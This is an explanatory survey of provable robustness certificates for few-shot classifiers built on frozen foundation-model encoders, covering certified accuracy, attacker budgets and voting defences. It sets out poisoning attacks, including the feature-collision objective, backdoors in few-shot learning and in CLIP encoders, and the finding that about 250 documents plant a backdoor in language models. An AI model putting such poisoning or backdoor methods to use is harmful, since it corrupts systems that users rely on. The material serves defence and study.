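# Provable robustness certificates for few-shot classifiers built on foundation models

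## Few-shot classifiers and what a certificate promises

A few-shot classifier sorts inputs into classes using only a handful of labelled examples of each class. A handful is enough because a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, already supplies a good description of the input. OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 are the usual choices for images. To tell bird species apart, a user runs a few photographs of each species through the foundation model and fits a very small classifier to its outputs, without training a network.

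Using so few examples makes the classifier easy to attack. If a class is defined by five photographs from the web, each carries a fifth of the weight, so an attacker who alters even one can considerably influence the classifier's predictions. Altering the examples or their labels before the user builds the classifier is called poisoning. An attacker can instead alter the input to be classified. Many defences have only empirical support, meaning that the attacks people have tried fail against them. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack within a stated limit changes the prediction. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) offered a "certificate of robustness" for small neural networks. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) later proposed *FCert*, which they describe as the first certified defence against poisoning for few-shot classifiers.

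### From an encoder to a class

The classifier uses the foundation model's encoder, a function $g$ that turns an input $x$ into a vector $g(x)$, called the embedding of $x$. The encoder is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change for the new task. The classifier relies on the fact that inputs with similar content tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The same approach applies to data other than images. Wang and colleagues also classified newsgroup posts by topic, using text embeddings from Google and OpenAI.

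The labelled examples form the support set $D$. A task with $C$ classes and $K$ support examples per class is a $C$-way $K$-shot task, so a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support examples. The $i$-th example of class $c$ is written $x_i^c$. The query is the new input to be classified, and the head is the rule that turns embeddings into a class.

The simplest head comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, who trained an encoder specially for it; users of foundation models apply the same rule to a frozen one. Average the embeddings of each class to get its prototype $e_c$, then pick the class with the nearest prototype:

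$$e_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i^c), \qquad \hat y = \arg\min_c \|g(x) - e_c\|_2 .$$

A linear probe instead fits a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class, usually by logistic regression on the support embeddings, and predicts

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \; w_c^\top g(x) + b_c .$$

The prototype head is itself a linear classifier, as Snell and colleagues show by expanding the squared distance: $-\|g(x)-e_c\|^2 = -\|g(x)\|^2 + 2e_c^\top g(x) - \|e_c\|^2$. The first term is the same for every class and drops out, leaving a linear rule with $w_c = 2e_c$ and $b_c = -\|e_c\|^2$. The two heads differ in where their weights come from, and this matters for certification. One can write down exactly how an altered example changes weights computed from an average, but this is much harder for weights from a fitted model. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation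 Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) make this complaint about the more elaborate few-shot heads in general.

CLIP permits a head that needs no examples at all. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so that an image and its own text get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs do not. To classify, embed a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." for each class, scale the result to length one, call it $t_c$, and compare:

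$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \; g(x)^\top t_c .$$

This is a zero-shot classifier, also linear, with weights made from the class names. It has no support set, so there is nothing to poison at this stage. Averaged over 20 datasets, it matched logistic regression on the same embeddings with four examples per class. However, Radford and colleagues found it weak on specialised material such as satellite images and lymph-node tumours, where a user would most want examples.

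### A small example, and two ways to break it

In a simple example, a 2-way 3-shot task uses an encoder whose embeddings have two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$ (real embeddings have hundreds). The query is a photograph of a dog.

| | Embeddings | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Cat examples | (−3, 0), (−2, 1), (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| Dog examples | (1, −1), (2, 1), (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Query | (0.4, 0.3) | |

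The squared distance from the query is 5.85 to the cat prototype and 2.65 to the dog prototype, so the prototype rule predicts "dog". The boundary between the classes is the line $z_1 = 0$. A linear probe that maximizes the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples on both sides has the same boundary. Suppose the class names have embeddings $t_{cat} = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $t_{dog} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The zero-shot scores are then 0 for cat and 0.48 for dog, so all three heads predict "dog".

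Suppose an attacker alters the first cat picture so that its embedding moves from (−3, 0) to (0, 0). The cat prototype moves to (−1, 0), and its squared distance to the query falls to 2.05. This is less than the dog prototype's 2.65, so the answer becomes "cat". The linear probe also answers "cat", because its boundary moves to $2z_1 - z_2 = 1.5$ and the query is on the cat side. Only the zero-shot head still answers "dog". Wang and colleagues describe a feature collision attack that can do this to real images. It searches for a small change to a cat picture that brings its embedding close to that of the query. The picture still shows a cat and its label is still correct, so a person looking through the support set may well see nothing wrong.

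A certificate applies only to the exact head it was derived for, down to the choice of distance. Lai and colleagues, for example, write the prototype rule with the inner product $g(x)^\top e_c$ in place of the distance. In the example, that version gives cat −0.4 and dog 0.8 after the attack, so the answer stays "dog". An attacker can still defeat it by moving the same cat example to (10, 0).

The other attack changes the query instead of the support set. For example, a slight change to the dog photograph could move its embedding from (0.4, 0.3) to (−0.1, 0.3). The squared distances would then be 3.70 to cat and 4.50 to dog, so the answer would flip from dog to cat. This time the zero-shot head would flip as well, with 0.30 for cat against 0.18 for dog. An attacker who poisons examples cannot change the class names, but the class names give no protection against a change to the query.

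The attacker here changes pixels, and how far the embedding then moves depends on the encoder. Computing that distance exactly for a deep network is NP-complete, and Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that exact methods have difficulty scaling to modern networks. This is one reason to use randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over noisy copies of the input.

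### Certificate, certified accuracy, empirical accuracy

Let $M(x; D)$ be the class that the classifier built from $D$ assigns to the query $x$, and let $\mathcal{B}(D,T)$ be the set of all support sets an attacker can produce from $D$ by altering at most $T$ examples. A certificate against poisoning at size $T$ is a proof that

$$M(x; D_p) = M(x; D) \quad \text{for every } D_p \in \mathcal{B}(D,T).$$

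The largest $T$ for which this holds is the certified poisoning size $T^*$, which varies by query. For the query above, the prototype rule has $T^* = 0$, because altering one picture changed the prediction. A plain average can never do better against an attacker who can place an embedding anywhere. For instance, moving the first cat example to (4.2, 0.9) puts the cat prototype exactly on the query. Certified defences against poisoning therefore use voting or trimming instead of a plain average.

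The guarantee takes the same form when the query is altered. Mangal and colleagues call a classifier $F$ locally robust at $x$ if $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. They call a certifier sound if it never reports that a classifier is robust where it isn't. Methods that rely on random sampling are sound only with a stated high probability. A sound certifier can still be incomplete, as many are, which means it can fail to find a proof even where no successful attack exists. A "not certified" result therefore doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

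To summarise a whole test set $Q$, Wang and colleagues count the queries that the classifier gets right and that also have a large enough certified size:

$$\text{certified accuracy at } T = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} \mathbb{1}[\hat y = y]\cdot \mathbb{1}[T^*(x) \ge T].$$

Here $y$ is the true class, and each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Empirical accuracy is simpler. We run a particular attack and count the answers that are still correct. Five invented queries show how the two relate.

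| Query | True class | Prediction without attack | Largest $T$ with a proof | Prediction under one tested attack, $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | dog | 2 | dog |
| B | dog | dog | 0 | cat |
| C | cat | cat | 1 | cat |
| D | cat | dog | 2 | dog |
| E | cat | cat | 0 | cat |

Without an attack, the accuracy is 80%. At $T = 1$, the certified accuracy is 40% (A and C) and the empirical accuracy is 60% (A, C and E). The accuracy under the worst attack must lie between these two figures. Certified queries stay correct under every attack within the budget, so the worst attack cannot push accuracy below 40%. The tested attack is also within the budget, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed 60%. The gap is due entirely to query E. Either a better attack would flip it or a better proof would certify it, but the table doesn't show which.

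Mangal and colleagues point out that empirical accuracy also depends on the attacks available at the time of the test, so a stronger attack can lower it later. In papers that use loss instead of accuracy, the bounds are reversed, so an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and a certificate gives an upper bound.

Empirical accuracy under attack should never fall below certified accuracy, so comparing the two is a simple way to check for errors. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports this comparison for a certified image classifier, using AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Empirical accuracy was higher than certified accuracy at every budget. A lower value would have meant that the proof, the code or the attack's budget was wrong. The expected result is less conclusive, because a weak attack can also produce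 it.

The formula above takes the worst attack on each query separately, as if the attacker could prepare a new poisoned support set for each one. Often the attacker has to use one poisoned set for all queries. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives an example with two queries and a budget large enough to flip either one but not both. Neither query is certifiable, so the query-by-query count is 0%, yet no single attack can push accuracy below 50%. The count is still a valid lower bound on accuracy under a shared attack, but it can be loose. That paper calls the count "certified fraction" and uses "certified accuracy" for the bound under one shared attack. Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues use "certified accuracy" for the query-by-query count, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which is meant.

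### An unchanged prediction may be wrong

Query D in the table is a cat that the classifier labels "dog", with a certificate up to $T = 2$. The certificate is valid because it guarantees that the label stays the same within that budget, whether or not the label is correct. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "dog" has a certificate for every query at every budget, yet half its answers are wrong on a balanced 2-way task. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions. The share of certified queries (60% in the table at $T = 1$) includes wrong predictions, so it is a poor figure to report on its own.

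The guarantee is still useful to a user who suspects that the support set is already poisoned. If at most $T$ examples were altered, then altering at most $T$ examples would restore the clean set. A certificate at size $T$ computed on the suspect set therefore proves that the clean set would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because its correctness depends on the encoder and the examples.

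### "Certifiable" in learning theory

Some papers on few-shot learning use the word "certifiable" for a guarantee that involves no attacker. Rezk, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Model Diffusion for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, bound the average error of a classifier on new data from the same source as the support set. Their method generates a finite list of $N$ candidate models, before looking at the new task, and picks the one that fits the $n$ support examples best. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of those examples,

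$$R \le r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $r$ is the error rate on the support set and $R$ the expected error rate on new inputs.

The square-root term is the penalty for choosing among many candidates with little data. Rezk and colleagues used 20,000 candidates for images. With $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.28 for a 5-way 16-shot task ($n = 80$). For a 2-shot task ($n = 10$) it is about 0.80, which alone equals the error rate of random guessing among five classes. This fits their finding that the bound is informative only with at least four examples per class. On bird photographs with 16 examples per class, the median bound on the error was 0.36, while the measured accuracy averaged 88.4%. Ordinary gradient-based tuning reached 90.3%, but its median bound of 2.58 was "vacuous", meaning uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1.

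Recent papers use the term this way. *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning* has nearly the same abstract and describes its guarantee as one about accuracy on unseen data. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, obtain informative bounds from as few as 100 examples, and describe such certification as only "the first of many requirements" for trust in high-stakes uses.

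A bound on $R$ concerns an average over untampered inputs. It can be excellent even when a tiny change to any single query would flip the classifier's answer. It also assumes that the support examples are drawn independently from the task, which is no longer true after poisoning. If somebody swaps one cat picture, as in the example above, the bound can still be computed, but its proof no longer applies.

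## Stating what the attacker may change

A certificate rules out only the attacks within its budget, so whoever writes one has to define that budget exactly. A few-shot classifier's prediction depends on the support set, the query and the encoder, and an attacker might change any of them.

For the support set, the budget usually limits how many examples the attacker may change. The attacker can replace up to $T$ examples with anything, because someone who can plant a picture on the web can choose any picture. For the query, the budget limits the distance, usually Euclidean (l2), between the original pixels and the altered ones. A count wouldn't work because there is only one query, and replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat would also change the correct answer. There is no usable budget yet for changes to the encoder, and Wang and colleagues leave certified few-shot classification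 with a compromised foundation model to future work.

The table sorts the main certificates by the attack they cover. LeFCert, the method of Lai and colleagues, combines the support examples with the embedded class names. Its variants LeFCert-L and LeFCert-C use different budgets.

| What the attacker alters | Budget | Certificates that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Support examples, in any class | $T$ in total | Voting over parts of the support set, nearest-neighbour voting, FCert, LeFCert |
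| Support examples, in every class | $T$ per class | FCert; any certificate from the first row at size $C \cdot T$ |
| Support examples, each only slightly | $T$ in total, each within a set l2 distance | LeFCert-L |
| Support examples, to spoil many predictions at once | $T$ in total, shared by all queries | LeFCert-C |
| The query | l2 distance | Randomized smoothing of the predicted class or of the embedding |
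| The encoder or its pre-training data | None available | None |

A support-set certificate and a query certificate together don't guarantee robustness against an attacker who changes both the support set and the query. The query certificate holds only for the classifier built from $D$, and poisoning $D$ produces a different classifier that the certificate doesn't cover.

### Counting altered examples

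Wang and colleagues define two budgets for the support set. Let $T^c$ be the number of altered examples in class $c$. In a group attack the attacker alters at most $T$ examples in total, wherever they are. In an individual attack the limit applies to each class separately:

$$\text{group: } \sum_{c=1}^{C} T^c \le T, \qquad \text{individual: } T^c \le T \text{ for every class } c.$$

The individual attacker can therefore alter up to $C \cdot T$ examples. In a 5-way 5-shot task with $T = 2$, the individual attacker can alter 10 of the 25 examples, while the group attacker can alter only 2. Two papers that both report certified accuracy "at $T = 2$" may be describing very different attackers.

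A certificate against the individual attack at size $T$ also holds against the group attack at size $T$, since every group attack of that size is a permitted individual attack. In the other direction, guaranteeing robustness to the individual attack at size $T$ generally requires a group certificate at size $C \cdot T$, but $2T$ is enough for a rule such as FCert, which scores each class from its own examples alone. Only the dog and cat examples affect whether "cat" overtakes "dog", and the individual attacker can change $T$ of each.

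The right budget depends on how the pictures were collected. The group attack fits if one outsider contributed a few files to a shared folder. The individual attack is closer if the user ran a separate web search for each class and distrusts some of the results from every search.

Under both budgets, the attacker knows the clean support set, the classification rule with its settings, and the encoder's parameters, so the guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy. The attacker may change labels as well as inputs, but every class must still have exactly $K$ examples after the attack. Wang and colleagues argue that this condition is realistic because the user picks the support examples and can pick the same number for each class. Lai and colleagues impose the same condition.

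The condition excludes the simple attack of changing one label. If someone relabels a dog picture as "cat" in the 2-way 3-shot example, the classes have four and two members, so the support set is outside the budget. A user who builds the classifier from this unbalanced set has no guarantee. If the user notices, drops one of the four pictures labeled "cat" and adds a new dog picture, the repaired set differs from the clean one by at most one example in each class. A certificate covers it at $T = 1$ for the individual attack or $T = 2$ for the group attack.

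### Feature collision

The best-known attack on a classifier with a frozen encoder needs a single picture. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from the query $x$ they want misclassified and an ordinary picture $b$ from the class they want as the answer. They then look for an image $p$ that resembles $b$ to a person and $x$ to the encoder:

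$$p = \arg\min_{z} \; \|g(z) - g(x)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|z - b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term pulls the embedding of the candidate $z$ towards that of the query. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the pixels of $z$ close to $b$. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the first term and a step that moves the image back towards $b$. This is a clean-label attack because the label of $p$ stays correct.

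Shafahi and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a network that distinguished dogs from fish. They froze everything except the last layer, which they trained on 900 pictures of each class plus one picture crafted to make the network misclassify a chosen test image. They repeated this for each of 1,099 test images, and the network got the chosen image wrong every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on the other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so a user who measured it would hardly notice the drop.

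They attribute the perfect success rate to the last layer having 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples. Such a layer can fit every example, including the crafted one, so the query, whose embedding is almost the same, gets the crafted example's label. A few-shot linear probe can fit its examples even more easily, since it has perhaps 25 of them and hundreds of coordinates. Retraining all the layers made the attack much harder, because the network could learn to move the crafted picture's embedding back among its own class. The attack then succeeded at most 60% of the time, with about 50 crafted pictures.

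The prototype rule resists a little better. The gap between a prototype and the query is the average of the gaps between the class's examples and the query:

$$e_c - g(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(g(x_i^c) - g(x)\big).$$

A perfect collision sets one of these terms to zero. If the altered example was typical of its class, the distance to the prototype shrinks to $(K-1)/K$ of its original value, or two thirds for three examples and four fifths for five. Even so, altering one cat picture was enough to flip the answer in the earlier example. With more examples per class, or a less ambiguous query, the attacker would have to alter several pictures or push one embedding past the query.

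Wang and colleagues adapt this attack to their two budgets when they test undefended classifiers. For the individual attack, they create $T$ collisions in every wrong class and replace $T$ examples of the true class with pictures unlike the query. For the group attack, they put all $T$ collisions into the wrong class whose prototype is nearest. They also drop the second term of the objective, so the changes to a picture no longer have to be inconspicuous. This is fair because the certificate doesn't assume a stealthy attacker. Their group attack leaves the true class unchanged, but according to their own analysis, the best attack may split its budget between the true class and one rival. The accuracy they measure may therefore overstate how well undefended classifiers withstand the best group attack.

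Feature collision needs the encoder's parameters. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the attack as reliable when the attacker has them and hindered by differences between encoders when the attacker does not. Anyone can download CLIP or DINOv2, so a threat model for classifiers built on them should assume the attacker has the parameters.

### Attacks that change many pictures slightly

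Feature collision targets one query, whereas the attack in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) tries to ruin a classifier's predictions on all queries. It builds the classifier from the altered support set, measures the loss on a sample of queries, and backpropagates through that construction to find the pixel changes that raise the loss most. Because the attack optimizes the altered images together, their effects can reinforce each other. No pixel may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$.

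The attack altered 20% of the examples in every class, by at most 5% of the pixel range. In a 5-shot task this would be an individual attack with $T = 1$. Accuracy on queries not used to craft the attack fell from 52.2% to 14.8% on ImageNet, from 71.4% to 8.9% on bird species, and only from 90.3% to 68.9% on handwritten digits. An attack that needs less computation, which perturbs each image separately to fool the finished classifier and then puts it in the support set, left ImageNet accuracy at 42.8%.

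The classifier in those tests adjusts its encoder to each support set, which gives the attacker another way to influence its predictions. The attack also works without this adjustment. When Oldewage and colleagues used a frozen encoder with a prototype head and allowed changes twice as large, the attack reduced ImageNet accuracy from 54.1% to 16.0%.

The attack transfers poorly to an encoder it wasn't made for. With half the support set altered and a much larger $\epsilon$, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the attacker's own model, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on a model with a different encoder. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021) describes an earlier attack, Meta-Attack, for an attacker with even less to work with, who gets no feedback from queries and has to use the loss on the support set itself.

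A backdoor attack alters both the support set and the query. The classifier behaves normally until a query contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. In *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) first tried six standard backdoors on 5-way 5-shot tasks. With so few pictures, the classifier learned either the trigger or the classes but not both, and the mislabelled or visibly marked pictures were easy to spot.

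In their own attack, the attacker first designs a trigger that moves any picture's embedding far from its normal place. The attacker then adds faint noise, but not the trigger, to the support set. The noise on the target class's examples draws their embeddings towards those of triggered pictures, and different noise on all the other examples pushes theirs away. When the trigger later appears on a query, the nearest class is the target class.

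| Few-shot method | Triggered queries given the attacker's class | Accuracy on normal queries | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer fitted to the support set (Baseline++) | 89.1% | 65.5% | 71.4% |
| Network tuned on the support set (MAML) | 81.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| Nearest prototype (ProtoNet) | 60.1% | 61.6% | 69.9% |

The attack changes each pixel of a support picture by at most 8/255 of its range, which is too little for a person to see. But it alters every picture in the support set, so a budget on the number of altered examples can't cover it, because no clean example remains for a proof to rely on. A budget on the size of each change might cover it in principle. The pictures are 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 4.6 (with values from 0 to 1). The trigger on the query is a visible patch of 16 × 16 pixels,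 which can give a distance of up to 27.7. A certificate against this backdoor would have to cover both distances at once. Limiting how many examples an attacker alters is separate from limiting how visible the changes are, and a proof that assumes one limit gives no protection against an attacker who keeps only to the other.

### A fixed encoder

The proofs for FCert and LeFCert require that the attack not change the encoder $g$. An attacker who alters $T$ pictures then changes at most $T$ embeddings, and the embeddings of the query and the remaining pictures stay the same.

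Fine-tuning the encoder on the support set breaks this guarantee. The altered picture influences the encoder's parameters, which can move all 25 support embeddings and the query's, so limiting the attacker to one picture no longer limits how many distances change. Voting methods avoid the problem if each voter tunes its own copy of the encoder on its own part of the support set, since an altered picture then affects only the voters that use it. If the voters share one encoder tuned on the full set, voting methods lose the guarantee too.

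The popular ways of adapting CLIP differ on this point. Lai and colleagues list several, including CoOp, which replaces the fixed wording around a class name with learnable tokens and fits them to the support examples, and CLIP-Adapter, which trains extra layers on top of the embeddings. As *BadPromptFL* (2025) explains, the learned tokens enter the text encoder along with the class name, so the class embedding $t_c$ depends on the support set. Poisoned support examples can therefore affect a prompt-tuned classifier, though they cannot affect the zero-shot one. CoOp leaves the image encoder unchanged, so a certificate computed only from image embeddings remains valid, but one that also uses the class embeddings does not.

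Recent attacks exploit the tuned parts. *BadPromptFL* describes a backdoor threat to prompts that several parties tune together. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) reviews backdoors in adapter layers and in learned visual prompts, including one with a "switch token" that turns the malicious behaviour on and off. A user who downloads a ready-made prompt or adapter should count it as part of the encoder. The certificate can still hold if the user then keeps the download fixed, but a backdoor in it could make the certified answer wrong.

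### A trusted encoder

Wang and colleagues also assume that a trusted party trained and distributed the foundation model. Their theorem doesn't need this assumption. It takes the distances between embeddings as given, so it holds even for a backdoored encoder, as long as that encoder stays fixed. But without a trusted encoder, the user loses the reason to believe that the certified prediction is correct.

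Suppose the encoder in the 2-way 3-shot example maps every picture with a certain sticker to (−2, 0), the centre of the cats. A dog photographed with the sticker then has squared distances of 1, 1 and 2 to the cat examples and 10, 17 and 25 to the dog examples. A rule that compares the middle distance of each class labels it "cat". If the attacker replaces one example of each class, the label stays the same, because the middle cat distance can't rise above 2 and the middle dog distance can't fall below 10. The wrong label therefore has a valid certificate. An effective backdoor tends to produce large certificates, because it places the query close to the target class's examples. Certified accuracy on ordinary test pictures doesn't reveal the problem, since none of them carries the sticker.

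A certificate for the query gives some protection here. If it proves that no change within distance $r$ alters the prediction for a clean picture, then adding a trigger smaller than $r$ cannot alter it, even if the encoder was trained to respond to that trigger. The guarantee does not cover large patches.

Backdoors can survive in frozen encoders. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced five published backdoors in CLIP, froze each model and reused it in several ways. For three of them, classifiers built on the image embeddings assigned nearly 100% of triggered pictures from a ten-class data set to the attacker's class. The same three models almost never returned the attacker's target in searches that match images with text (0.0001), so a vendor's test of text search would have missed the backdoor. Swapping components showed that the backdoor was in the image encoder,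 which is the component few-shot classifiers use. The attack succeeded in over 99.9% of cases with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, and in about 10% with the reverse combination, which is chance level for ten classes.

Fine-tuning the encoder does not reliably protect against backdoors. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor designed to become active when a user fine-tunes the encoder. After light tuning that updated 2.54% of the parameters, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer on 54.98% of images containing the trigger, and its accuracy on normal images was 96.21%. Freezing the encoder presumably leaves this backdoor dormant, and also keeps the support-set certificate valid.

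### How little it takes to poison pre-training

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a foundation model by publishing on the web, because these models are trained on web data. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes the usual threat model, in which the attacker adds image-caption pairs to the pre-training data but has no control over the training. In targeted poisoning, the added pairs cause the model to misclassify one particular image. In a backdoor attack, they combine random images containing a trigger with captions for the attacker's chosen class.

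The number of poisoned pairs can be small. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons the captions, reached full strength in targeted attacks with 35 pairs per target image. Its backdoors passed 80% success on the paper's retrieval measures with 75 pairs when triggered by a word and 250 when triggered by a sentence, though a noisier data set required more. These figures may overstate the danger to few-shot image classifiers. Xiang and colleagues reproduced five attacks, including ToxicTextCLIP, and found that its effect did not carry over reliably to any reuse of the model that they tested.

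The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model barely grows with the model's size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents reliably planted a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 documents did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor made the model useless whenever the trigger appeared, and the experiments didn't test embeddings, so the result applies to few-shot text classifiers only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a larger training set may not dilute the poison.

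Wang and colleagues argue that the existing attacks matter little for their purpose. Targeted poisoning changes the embeddings of only a few chosen images, while their certified accuracy concerns a large set of test inputs, and an untargeted attack they cite would need control of the entire pre-training set. Their argument is reasonable for an average over many queries, but it doesn't help a user whose one important query is the target, and it doesn't address backdoors, where the attacker can put the trigger on any query.

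Filtering the pre-training data helps only against attacks that the filter detects. *TraceGuard* (2026) removes suspicious image-caption pairs by checking whether several kinds of features agree, and its evaluation includes attackers who know how the filter works. Some of them evaded detection only by weakening their attack, but one backdoor became harder to detect without becoming less effective.

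Certifying the pre-training data would take a great deal of computation with present methods. The voting argument used for support sets could in principle apply if the user split the pre-training data into separate parts, trained one encoder on each, and took a vote among the resulting classifiers. Each poisoned document could then corrupt at most one voter. But outvoting 250 corrupted voters would require at least 501 separately trained encoders, even if all the clean ones agreed.

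## Certifying against poisoned examples by splitting the support set and voting

One altered example can defeat the prototype rule because every example influences the same classifier. The user can avoid this by splitting the support set into separate parts, building a small classifier from each, and taking a vote. An altered example can then change only one vote. This is true however the small classifiers work, so the method covers any head, including heads too complicated to analyse directly.

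In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), Levine and Feizi (2020) proved the guarantee for networks trained on tens of thousands of images. The few-shot version needs very little compute. Wang and colleagues used the prototype rule in every part, and building the whole ensemble with CLIP took about 10 milliseconds.

### From the vote gap to a certificate

Number the classes from 1 to $C$, and let $n_c$ be the number of parts whose classifier predicts class $c$ for the query. DPA answers with the class that has the most votes, and a tie goes to the class with the lower number. Suppose the attacker alters examples in $s$ of the parts. In the worst case, all $s$ parts had voted for the winning class $a$ and now vote for a rival $b$, so $a$ loses $s$ votes and $b$ gains $s$. The answer stays $a$ as long as, for every rival $b$,

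$$n_a - s \;\ge\; n_b + s + \mathbb{1}[b<a].$$

The indicator is 1 when $b$ would win a tie. Solving for $s$ gives the largest number of spoiled parts that the vote can withstand:

$$s^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{b\neq a}\big(n_b + \mathbb{1}[b<a]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

Suppose 9 of 10 parts vote "dog" and 1 votes "cat". Three spoiled parts can narrow the vote to 6–4, four can produce a 5–5 tie, and five can make "cat" win 6–4. So $s^*$ is 4 if "dog" wins ties against "cat", and 3 if it doesn't.

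Four spoiled parts mean four altered examples only if each altered example stays in its part. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part by a hash of its content (they use the sum of its pixel values), so adding or deleting an image never moves the others. But replacing an image can remove it from one part and put the new image in another, spoiling both. Under this scheme, the 9–1 vote certifies only two replacements, or one if "dog" loses ties.

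In a few-shot task, the user can do better by assigning examples to fixed slots, with the first example of each class in part 1, the second in part 2, and so on. Each replacement then corrupts only one part, and the 9–1 vote has $T^* = 4$ or 3. The attacker must not be able to influence the slots. If the user sorts the pictures by file name, for instance, renaming one picture can shift many others into new parts. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) analyses majority votes under the same restriction, where the attacker may replace examples but not reorder them.

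The proof also requires that an untouched part always produce the same classifier. The prototype rule meets this requirement automatically. For neural networks, Levine and Feizi had to sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

The certificate also offers some protection against backdoors, since the certified query may itself contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection assumes the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. That assumption is doubtful for a frozen encoder, because a trigger like Liu and colleagues' changes an image's embedding by itself.

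Because $s^*$ can't exceed half the number of parts, a large certificate requires many parts, which leaves each classifier fewer examples to learn from. When Levine and Feizi increased the number of parts from 1,200 to 3,000 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the median certificate rose from 448 to 509 inserted or deleted images, but the average accuracy of a single classifier fell from 77.0% to 49.5%. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* eases this trade-off by giving each example to several classifiers in a fixed pattern, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) reports larger certificates than either method.

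### One altered example per class

DPA gives weak guarantees against the individual attack, in which the attacker may alter $T$ examples of every class. In a 5-way 10-shot task, the natural split has 10 parts, each with one example of every class. At $T = 1$ the attacker can alter one example per class, each in a different part, and so could change five of the 10 votes. A 9–1 vote cannot be certified because it withstands at most four changed votes, and a 10–0 vote can be certified only if the predicted class wins every tie. At $T = 2$ the attacker can alter an example in all 10 parts, so no query can be certified.

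The problem is worse with fewer examples per class. In a 5-way 5-shot task, altering one example per class can affect all five parts. The same holds for the 10-way 10-shot and 15-way 15-shot tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, because they also have as many classes as parts.

This failure comes partly from the proof, which treats each part as a black box and assumes that any altered example can turn its vote to any class. Suppose all 10 parts vote "dog" and each uses the prototype rule on one example per class. Altering a bird example can turn that part's vote to "bird", but not to "cat". "Cat" can gain votes only where the attacker alters a cat or a dog example, which at $T = 1$ means two parts. In the worst case, "dog" keeps 5 votes, one rival gets 2 and the others get 1 each, so "dog" still wins. A proof that uses the structure of the head can therefore certify queries that the general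 argument cannot. At $T = 2$, however, the attacker can take every vote away from "dog", so this argument fails as well.

### Bagging

Bagging draws the voters' examples at random, with replacement, so the parts overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive a certificate from the probability that a voter sees an altered example. Let the support set have $N$ examples and let each voter use $M$ of them. A voter avoids all $T$ altered examples with probability $(1 - T/N)^M$. Write $p_a$ and $p_b$ for the probabilities that a random voter picks the winning class and the runner-up. The spoiled voters can move the gap by at most twice their share, so the answer is safe if

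$$p_a - p_b \;>\; 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{T}{N}\right)^{M}\right].$$

Jia and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the head. On MNIST, with 1,000 voters each trained on 100 examples, they certified 91.1% of test images against 100 altered training examples.

Computing $p_a$ and $p_b$ exactly would require training a voter on every possible subsample, and there are far too many. The method instead trains a limited number of voters and computes a lower confidence bound on $p_a$ and an upper one on $p_b$. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, whereas DPA's guarantee is deterministic.

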